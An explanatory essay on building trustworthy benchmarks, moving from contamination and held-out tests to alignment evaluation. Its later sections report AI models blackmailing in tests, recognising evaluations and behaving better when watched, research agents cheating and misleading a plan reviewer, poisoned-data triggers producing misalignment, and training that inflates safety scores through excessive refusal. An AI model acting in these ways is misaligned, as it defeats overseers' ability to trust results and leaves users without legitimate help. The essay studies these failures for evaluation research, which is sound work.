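Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are correct, but they support different claims. The 100% is more relevant to a company that will use the model with OpenAI's memory features, while the 70.3% is better for comparing models under identical conditions. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% would combine a change of model with a change of setup. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between those two models.

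OpenAI chose its two settings after seeing a low score, which counts as tuning. Luck probably explains little of the gain, because OpenAI made only two changes, both were general features of its software, and there was a clear reason for them to help. The adapted setup also raised the scores of later models. But a developer who tries 40 settings and reports the best has the same problem as one who reports the best of 50 versions.

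The model's reasoning effort is another setting to fix in advance. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort. In the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the "low" level scored lower than no reasoning. In the adapted setup, they ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%, so reporting the best of the six made little difference.

The system that runs sometimes differs from the one the team specified. When Epoch AI tested an open model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosting companies, one host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so all three levels performed the same. A short rehearsal on items that do not count towards the score can catch such mistakes.

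### Items dated after the freeze

A system cannot have trained on questions that did not exist when its developers froze it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. This suggests that it had memorized the older solutions.

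LiveCodeBench collects new programming contest problems with their publication dates, so evaluators can limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ends. MathArena runs models on mathematics competitions soon after students take them.

A recently published question may not be new, however. After the 2025 AIME exam, people found that close matches to some of its problems had been online for years. A recent publication date also gives no protection if the system can search the web during the test and somebody has posted the answers. And contest organizers decide what the new problems are about, so a live benchmark that uses them measures performance on contest problems, which may not be what the system's users need.

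CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has tested teams on unpublished structures since 1994. Every two years, the organizers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have worked out but not published, or expect to work out soon. The organizers release only each protein's amino acid sequence. Teams submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the laboratories' results. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round by a wide margin, and the result was convincing because no team could have looked up the answers.

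CASP uses proteins that laboratories happen to be studying, so they are not a random sample. Some laboratories also fail to solve their structures in time. In 2020 the organizers gave AlphaFold 2's predictions for seven unsolved proteins to the laboratories working on them, and four of the laboratories used the predictions to solve the structures. Those four structures would be poor labels for scoring AlphaFold 2 because its predictions helped produce them.

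The contract team could use the same method by freezing the assistant on 1 March and testing it on a sample of the questions that lawyers ask in April. The questions would have to come from lawyers who do not yet use the assistant, for the same reason that its log is a poor source.

### Items by outside authors

Authors with no stake in the system can still write bad questions. For *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) recruited 22 research groups to write a bioengineering benchmark. Each group wrote about 20 multiple-choice questions in its own field, for a total of 380. The head of each group reviewed its questions, and a central team then checked them all. Even so, a later audit of 40 questions found that 21 needed revision or removal.

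Outside authors can also produce a clustered sample. Ye and colleagues warn that a low score in one field may reflect how a few groups write questions, because only a few groups wrote the questions for each field. They recruited the 22 groups through existing academic networks, and the groups' 380 questions provide less information than 380 independent ones would. The same is true of several questions drawn from one contract.

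Having outsiders write the test also loses much of its value if they see the system's answers while they write, as contributors to Humanity's Last Exam did.

### Secret items

An organizer can also keep the items hidden. Truong and colleagues argue for keeping a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring rules) private and its design (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so) public. The SAT, the American college admissions test, works roughly like this. The College Board keeps its live questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

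Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from tuning a system to them, but a company that hosts a language model receives the full text of every question and can store it. An organizer can prevent this by running the system on its own machines. The winning entries in ARC Prize's contests can run offline, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one of its task sets as fully private. But most leading commercial models are available only through their developers' servers, so an organizer testing one has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions.

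Secrecy also makes the organizer harder to check. Scale AI, which owns the private SEAL leaderboards, also sells training data to model developers. Truong and colleagues point out that this data could resemble the test questions, which would give Scale AI's customers an advantage. Outsiders cannot look for such overlap or examine the questions a model failed. Some researchers therefore prefer to publish everything and keep adding new items. That makes errors easier to find, but the published items soon stop being held out.

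FrontierMath shows why it matters who can see secret items. Epoch AI released this benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's support until December, the month OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch AI kept a smaller holdout set, with solutions OpenAI could not see, to check independently whether OpenAI's scores carried over to those problems.

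A developer that can see the test problems can use scores on them to choose between versions of a model, even without training on them. A gap between scores on the visible problems and the held-out ones would reveal this, provided that the two sets are equally hard. The easiest way to ensure that is to choose at random which problems to hold out.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part. If that score covers the whole tier, it leaves little room for a gap between the problems OpenAI could see and those withheld from it. Even if a fifth of the problems were withheld and all of the model's failures were among them, the model would still have solved 90% of the withheld problems. This argument fails if the score covers only problems that OpenAI could see.

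An organizer can make a secret test easier to trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of the items and labels before the run. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash. When the organizer retires the test and releases the items and labels, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that nobody altered them after seeing the results. The hash does not show that the items were a fair sample, so the organizer still has to publish the sampling rule.

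### New domains

The last option is to test a system on a kind of task that nobody has trained it to do, which ARC-AGI-3 attempts with its games. Even a developer who has seen thousands of old questions then gains little from them.

A benchmark loses its novelty once it becomes popular, though, because developers then know what kind of task to expect. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, the winning score in the annual contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal reports. The contest used private puzzles, so the winners had not memorized them. But thousands of teams had spent the year building systems for this type of puzzle, so the score is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has prepared for.

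Test items from a new domain also rarely represent the target population. ARC Prize notes that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The contract team could test its assistant on shipping contracts, which the assistant has never handled. A good score would be evidence that the assistant can handle unfamiliar documents, but it would not establish that the assistant is 80% accurate on leases.

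Comparisons with people also need care. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two ordinary people "after selection and validation". People can therefore solve 100% of the tasks partly because of how the builders chose them, just as filtering lowered models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

For the contract assistant, the best test is a random sample of lawyers' questions that are new and kept secret. Random sampling makes the test representative, and using new, secret questions protects its independence.

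### How a held-out test wears out

A held-out test loses its independence faster when the developers learn more from each run. They learn very little from a bare "pass" or "fail".

This lets a team plan for several attempts. Suppose the team may try up to five versions on the same 400 items, learns only "fail" after each unsuccessful attempt, and stops at the first pass. If it reaches a third attempt, it has learned only that the first two versions failed, so the third version does not depend on which items the outsider drew. The five versions are in effect fixed in advance, and the team can divide its 5% risk of a false pass equally among them, allowing 1% for each.

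The pass mark then rises from 334 correct answers to 339. An assistant with a true accuracy of 85% has a 59% chance of passing on a given attempt, down from 82%. If the team sees the exact score or any question the assistant failed, the list is no longer fixed and this calculation does not apply.

Alternatively, the team can draw 2,000 items at the start, divide them at random into five sealed sets and open one for each attempt. This requires five times as much labelling, but the original pass mark applies to each set, and the team can study its failures after every run. Sealed sets are also useful for testing a commercial model whose developer may store the questions. Truong and colleagues recommend that organizers keep replacing hidden items for this reason.

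Tests also become less useful over time, even if nobody misuses them. If lawyers start asking about a new law, last year's questions may no longer represent the target population. Once every good system scores close to 100%, the test can no longer distinguish between them. The ARC Prize Foundation is already developing ARC-AGI-4, which it aims to launch in early 2027.

### Errors found after the run

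Some labels will be wrong even if the annotators work carefully. The written plan should include a blind review of the items, after which the organizer publishes both the original and corrected scores. If only one of the two scores is a pass, the team should treat the result as inconclusive and run a new test.

Ye and colleagues did some of this well. After running 21 models on their 380 questions, they took the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly. They shuffled the 40 questions and sent them to experts from the contributing groups, who did not know which were which. The experts wanted changes to 16 of the hard questions and 5 of the easy ones, often because the wording was ambiguous or more than one answer was defensible. The researchers withheld all 21 questions and recomputed every model's score on the other 359.

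The experts were blind to the results, but the choice of questions still depended on the models' answers. Removing 16 questions that almost every model had failed was bound to raise most scores. The top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 90.0% on the remaining 359 questions. If it had missed all 16 of the removed questions, it would have scored 86.3% on the full set.

A quarter of the easy questions needed revision even though every model had answered them correctly. If the same share of the 340 questions outside the audit needed revision, that would be about 85 more. An audit of 40 randomly chosen questions would probably have found fewer faults, but it would have made it possible to estimate the number in the whole benchmark.

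The researchers plan to reverse the order in future releases. Several experts will review each question before any model runs, and the organizers will settle disagreements by rules fixed in advance and then freeze the benchmark. Finding a faulty question during this review would not change any model's score, because no model would have been scored yet. The researchers also plan to reinstate the 19 questions that need revision, once the experts have corrected them.

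### Repairing a post-hoc benchmark

A team that already has a benchmark built after its system should use that benchmark only for development. For validation, it should have someone outside the team draw a fresh sample under a written rule.

Labelling a fresh sample takes time, but reweighting can make the old score more accurate in the meantime. The team sorts a random sample of lawyers' questions by kind, without having to answer them, and weights the benchmark score for each kind by its share of the sample. In the earlier example, this would change the assistant's score from 87.6% to 81.0%. The new score is less precise, because some questions count for more. If 6 of the benchmark's 200 questions are about scanned tables, which make up 10% of lawyers' questions, each of the 6 now moves the score by 1.7 points instead of 0.5. Reweighting does not remove any bias within each kind of question.

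If the benchmark has no scanned tables at all, no weighting can fix it. But the team can still work out how badly the assistant would have to do on them to overturn the result. Let *W* be the share of the target population that the benchmark leaves out, *D* the assistant's lead over its rival on the part that the benchmark covers, and *U* its lead on the part left out. Then

lead on the target population = (1 − *W*)*D* + *WU* = *D* − *W*(*D* − *U*)

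The lead disappears when *D* − *U*, the drop between the two parts, reaches *D* / *W*. Li calls this the break-even threshold. It requires no labels for the missing part, only its share of the population. For a lead of 4 points, it works out as follows:

| Share left out | Break-even drop | The assistant loses its overall lead if the rival leads on the missing part by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 points | 76 points |
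| 10% | 40 points | 36 points |
| 30% | 13.3 points | 9.3 points |
| 60% | 6.7 points | 2.7 points |

Only an extreme difference could reverse the result when the benchmark leaves out 5% of lawyers' questions, but an ordinary difference is enough when it leaves out 60%. Similarly, if the pass mark is 80% and the assistant scores 85% on a benchmark that leaves out 10% of the questions, its overall accuracy stays above the pass mark as long as it answers more than 35% of the missing questions correctly.

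The team can also use the threshold to work out how many items to label. Suppose scanned tables are 10% of the population, and an outsider draws and labels 30 of them at random. Only the rival is right on 8, and only the assistant is right on 5, so the rival leads by 10 points on scans, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 30. That limit is below the threshold of 36, so 30 labels are enough to conclude that scans do not reverse the order, provided that the assistant's 4-point lead is accurate. If the true lead could be as low as 2 points, the threshold falls to 18 and the team needs more labels.

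Li tested the threshold on WN18RR, which measures how well systems predict relations between word meanings in the WordNet dictionary. For each query, a system ranks candidate meanings, and the benchmark leaves out 63% of the candidates on average. The DistMult model led the ConvE model by 0.0057 in AUC, the chance that a system ranks the right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The break-even drop in this lead was 0.0090. When Li trained both models on the larger set and scored them on the missing candidates, the lead dropped by 0.0253, so ConvE was ahead by 0.0104 overall.

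This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models. It disappeared when Li weighted the missing candidates to match how common the original ones were, and it did not occur under another standard metric. Li also compared two subsets of SWE-bench, the collection of software bugs behind SWE-bench Verified, with the larger sets they came from. Of 276 pairs of systems, 4 changed order on one subset and 2 on the other, no more than on random subsets of the same size. But Li also describes earlier work on predicting chemical changes to proteins, in which an improvement measured on the benchmark became a loss in seven of eight tasks once the missing cases were restored.

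Missing cases therefore often do no harm, but nobody can tell from the benchmark alone whether they do. The threshold applies to scores that are averages over items or candidates, but not to some popular ranking metrics, such as the share of queries with the right answer in the top ten. It also assumes that the score on the covered part is unbiased. If the contract team wrote the questions in that part after tuning, *D* is already wrong, and the team needs the fresh sample before it can rely much on the calculation.

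## Alignment tests that are also used to guide training

AI developers also test for *alignment*, meaning whether a model pursues the goals that its developers and users intend. Signs of misalignment include lying, flattering users, seeking power and exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. When developers find such faults, they train the model until the faults disappear, and they often use results from the same tests to support a claim that the model is safe. The contract team could avoid reusing tests in this way by paying an outsider to sample lawyers' questions. But the situations that matter most for alignment are hard to sample, because many are rare and some have never happened.

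### Rejecting failures or training them away

A thought experiment that alignment researchers debated in 2025 shows that the way a developer uses a test matters a great deal. Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because a small change to a failing model's weights would make the model pass without making it aligned.

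One option is to save the test for the end. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and starts afresh with another idea. Out of 100 models trained this way, we would expect:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 aligned models | 9 | 1 |
| 90 misaligned models | 9 | 81 |

Passing the test raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs between five and six attempts on average to get one that passes.

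The other option is to penalize the model during training whenever it fails the test. Training adjusts the weights gradually, so it would tend to make the small change that lets a misaligned model pass while staying misaligned. Almost every model would then pass, and the chance that the model is aligned would stay at about 10%. Unlike the 50%, this figure is only a plausible guess, because it depends on the path that training takes.

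Similarly, asking strangers to translate a sentence is a fairly good way to find a French speaker if the question comes as a surprise. If a poster announces the sentence and a prize in advance, people who speak no French will look up the translation.

Real development usually falls between the two options. Developers rarely pick their next idea at random, and if a team studies why one model failed the test before training another, the test influences the system, as the Friday scores did for the contract team.

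### Correlated ideas, rare successes and useful proxies

The 50% figure assumes that each idea has its own independent chance of working. But the same community produces most of the ideas, so they may nearly all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if ten models fail before one passes, that model has only a 19% chance of being aligned, because so many failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes will end up with an aligned one 35% of the time.

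The test also helps much less if aligned models are very rare. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to 2%. Passing seven independent tests of this quality would raise it to 56%. However, a misaligned model that behaves well whenever it notices a test could pass all seven for that reason, so the tests would not be independent.

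A third objection is that training on an imperfect sign of alignment, or *proxy*, can be worthwhile even if it ruins the proxy as a test. Suppose that training on the proxy makes every model pass but also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. A passing model then has a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% if the developer had used the proxy only to reject failing models. This could happen if the developer trains on the proxy early, while the model is too weak to fake good behavior and its habits are still forming. Training on the proxy also makes sense if the developer can afford only one or two training runs.

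The thought experiment shows that passing a test is weaker evidence of alignment after training against that test, so any improvement has to come from better training. It does not prove that developers should keep every alignment test out of training. The developer would need another test to find out whether the share of aligned models rose to 60%.

### The dispute over Claude 4

A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. One critic soon argued that the assessment would not have stopped the release of a misaligned model. In the critic's view, Anthropic ran the same tests on successive versions, used the results to guide training and released a version once enough tests came out well. Every model released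 this way passes, so a pass is weak evidence that the model is aligned.

The critic described two kinds of misaligned model that could pass the tests. One recognizes tests and behaves well in order to be released. The other has learned to behave well in the situations tested but not in similar ones. The critic noted that Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, had examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, but had not examined the final one. The critic wanted Anthropic to reserve some tests for the final version, and wanted outsiders to do more testing.

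Researchers who worked on the assessment replied that they had not meant it to prove the model safe. They said the main argument for releasing Claude Opus 4 was that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. They also said they had spent most of their work actively searching for bad behavior and had used few fixed sets of questions. When they found that the model would sometimes resort to blackmail, they chose not to train it on similar scenarios, because they did not understand the cause and thought the fix would be too narrow.

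They conceded that an active search has the same problem, since a developer can keep training until its best testers find nothing. They had not held back any test until the end, nor kept training and testing completely separate. But they had given less weight to tests whose results had informed training, and said they had not trained very hard against the assessment as a whole. They also thought that if the model were deceptive, some earlier version would probably have shown it.

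That last argument is partly persuasive. A model that hides its goals has to do so starting with the first version that has them, and early versions are less capable. Failures in those versions are also evidence gathered before anyone could train them away. But the replies don't answer the central criticism. Without a test reserved for the final version, readers have to trust the developers' judgment about how much their training weakened each result as evidence.

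The critic acknowledged that even a reserved test would start to guide training once Anthropic fixed a failure it revealed, and suggested giving developers the results of some tests much less often.

### What later system cards promise

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, states that the company aims to minimize any overlap between its alignment tests and training that could make the assessment less reliable. Except where the card clearly marks otherwise, the tests do not share tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training, and many cover behavior that training does not directly target.

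This reduces the risk that the model has learned the test scenarios. Selection is still possible because Anthropic also ran tests throughout *post-training*, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. If developers use those results to choose between versions, the tests serve as a validation set.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations internally. It also had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but pointed out that it neglected how Claude Opus 5 behaves when managing other AI agents. This kind of review can catch omissions, but it is not independent, because both the model and the records it read were Anthropic's.

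In July, Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 to be very low. By September, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1, it had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", citing disclosures about how models had behaved in evaluations of cybersecurity rather than alignment.

### An experiment that gave each test a separate job

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, separated the tests used to guide training from the one used to judge the result. They studied ten failures, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about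 half an hour, and checked the scores.

The agents optimized three to five benchmarks per failure. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Raising a score from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together before taking a root, a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw their questions.

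Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. For each failure, they picked the leading method that did best on this benchmark. As they point out, this made the benchmark a validation set for the chosen method. The final test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test and rates its worst behavior from 1 to 10.

| Test | Influence on the chosen method |
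|---|---|
| Three to five known benchmarks | The agents tried to raise these scores. |
| One hidden benchmark | Chen and colleagues used it to choose among the leading methods. |
| Petri audit | None |

The hidden benchmark still provided some independent evidence. For all ten failures, the method that ranked first using only the known benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden one. In tests with Petri, the chosen methods reduced the bad behavior for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

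This is good validation evidence that the methods reduce these ten failures in new scenarios. It is weaker evidence about alignment in general, because the hidden benchmarks and audits were designed to test the same mechanism as the known benchmarks. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for instance, count as different mechanisms, and fixing one may not fix the other. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Scores on an instruction-following test also fell in all ten cases, and the check for lost ability was too imprecise to rule out drops of around ten points.

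### Optimizing a single benchmark

The improvements carried over only when the known benchmarks were varied. In a separate run on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page, the agents optimized just one benchmark. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two other benchmarks that agents normally optimized for this failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap; the negative figure means the model got worse.

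Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with disguised harmful requests. Three teams of agents each optimized a different benchmark and made progress on it, but their winning methods produced almost no change on average on benchmarks they had not optimized.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher benchmark score did not always mean a better audit result. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower Petri scores indicate safer behavior.

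| Method's rank on the known benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. For deception, the top-ranked method was no better than the middle-ranked one. Part of its lead on the benchmarks was probably luck, since it was the best of many attempts, but Chen and colleagues also suggest that such small models may not be able to become much safer. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

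In other experiments, the agents optimized Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it reached 65% on an alignment score based on Petri. The released model reached 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% was the best score from more than 50 attempts, which were guided by the same audit that scored them, so it may overstate how close the early version came to the released model.

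A run on a model with 32 billion parameters showed that refusing more requests is an easy way to raise such a score. The highest-scoring version got 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable version got 21.6. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the run's 73 rejections. Without that check, the agents would have produced a model that looked much safer mainly because it was less helpful.

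### Cheating by the automated researchers

Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 runs in their main experiments (2.4%) because the agents had cheated. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In 10, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating.

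Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, through a lucky resubmission, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. The 2.4% covers only detected cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases and was also the model behind the agents, so it may have failed to recognize some tricks as cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that agents with a stronger drive to score well could hide their cheating better.

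### Good behavior that depends on the wording

A model can pass a standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), using a known effect called *emergent misalignment*. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects.

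Mixing in ordinary, helpful conversations had seemed to prevent this. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such mixtures, then asked the models eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. They repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the coding data.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
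|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The trigger can also be unrelated to code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest consisted of harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned a fishing trip instead.

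Further training on good examples did not reliably remove the misbehavior. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, models first trained on insecure code could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. A developer who used the standard questions to decide when to stop training would have stopped too early.

These were small, artificial experiments with deliberately planted bad data, and the countermeasures usually made misaligned answers rarer even when the trigger was present. But the results show that a near-zero failure rate on one set of questions may not hold for slightly different ones, and someone who did not know about the fish recipes would have little reason to ask about fishing trips.

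Training meant to improve alignment can improve results mainly on tests that resemble the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared a model trained on stories about well-behaved AIs with one trained on stories about badly behaved AIs. The first did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the stories. The two did about equally well on more realistic conversations, and on tasks where the model acts as an agent, neither differed significantly from a model trained without such stories. If the researchers had used only the multiple-choice questions, the stories about well-behaved AIs would have looked much more effective.

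### Models that recognize tests

The tests in earlier sections rely on the assumption that a system treats a question the same way whether or not it is part of a test. That assumption is reasonable for a contract assistant finding the end date of a lease, but less so for a capable model in a scenario that offers it an obvious chance to misbehave.

Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported that the model recognized many alignment tests and "would generally behave unusually well" afterwards. Later models also recognize tests, and researchers have started to look for signs of this inside the model as well as in its output. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses such results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit conversations, signs inside the model suggested that awareness of being tested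 had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Telling a model that it is in a test can show whether that knowledge changes its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers just one task, but the result shows how misleading a test could be. Suppose a model cheated 7% of the time when it recognized a test and 34% of the time otherwise. If it recognized four tests in five, its measured rate would be about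 12%, but it would cheat 34% of the time in real use if it never mistook the work for a test.

Training can encourage this kind of reasoning even without alignment tests. OpenAI examined its o3 model during a stage of capability training that came before any safety training. The share of alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. More generally, it reasoned increasingly about how somebody might grade or monitor its work. This reasoning did not always improve its behavior, and the model sometimes guessed wrong about what the graders wanted.

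Later alignment training had mixed effects. On impossible coding tasks, the share of runs with reasoning about graders fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a task that tempts the model to falsify records, that share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether these larger drops meant the model had become more honest or had merely stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

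OpenAI also describes how fixing known failures could make this worse. When developers catch a model misbehaving in real use, they may turn the incident into a test and train later models to pass it. Misbehavior that nobody catches never becomes a test. Over several rounds, this could favor models that misbehave only when they are unlikely to be caught.

### Testing on real conversations

Prompts from real use are harder to recognize as tests and closer to the target population. Developers can sample these prompts from their own records, but usually can't share them with outsiders for privacy reasons. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had five OpenAI models write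 new final replies. They compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's private data.

The estimates were typically within a factor of three or four of the real rates, which is useful when the rates differ by a factor of thousands. They were only slightly worse on average when the judge couldn't see the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see either. But the errors were about 37 times larger for failures linked to agents, such as lying about using a tool, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. Those chats are also poorly suited to finding rare, deliberate sabotage.

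Sheahan and Carroll found that 11 models from several companies ranked almost exactly the same on WildChat as on Petri. Ordinary conversations could reveal something about more serious misalignment, or Petri's overall score could mostly reflect common faults, such as making up facts. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and the second would make Petri less useful as a test for rare and dangerous behavior.

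### Who can supply an independent test

An outside assessor has less reason than the developer to want a model to pass. To provide validation evidence, the assessor also needs access to the final version, scenarios the developer has not seen, and the freedom to publish a bad result. Apollo Research's assessment of Claude Opus 4 did not meet the first requirement, because it tested only an early version.

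Outsiders have tested later models too. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes alignment and cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. AI safety researchers at METR, an outside organization, produced findings on Claude Fable 5.1 that were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. Those findings support a claim about what the model can do, but provide little evidence about whether it is aligned.

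Assessors could examine a company's evidence as well as its models. One co-author of the Claude 4 assessment suggested, as a passing thought and not a plan, that neutral experts might one day skim the tens of thousands of pages of examples and small tests in Anthropic's internal records and say whether they agreed with its conclusions.

Such access would let assessors check how many versions the company tested and which results it used in training. Assessors could also draw scenarios from real internal work, keep them secret and run them on the final version. If the company then used training to remove the reported failures, assessors would need new scenarios for the next model.
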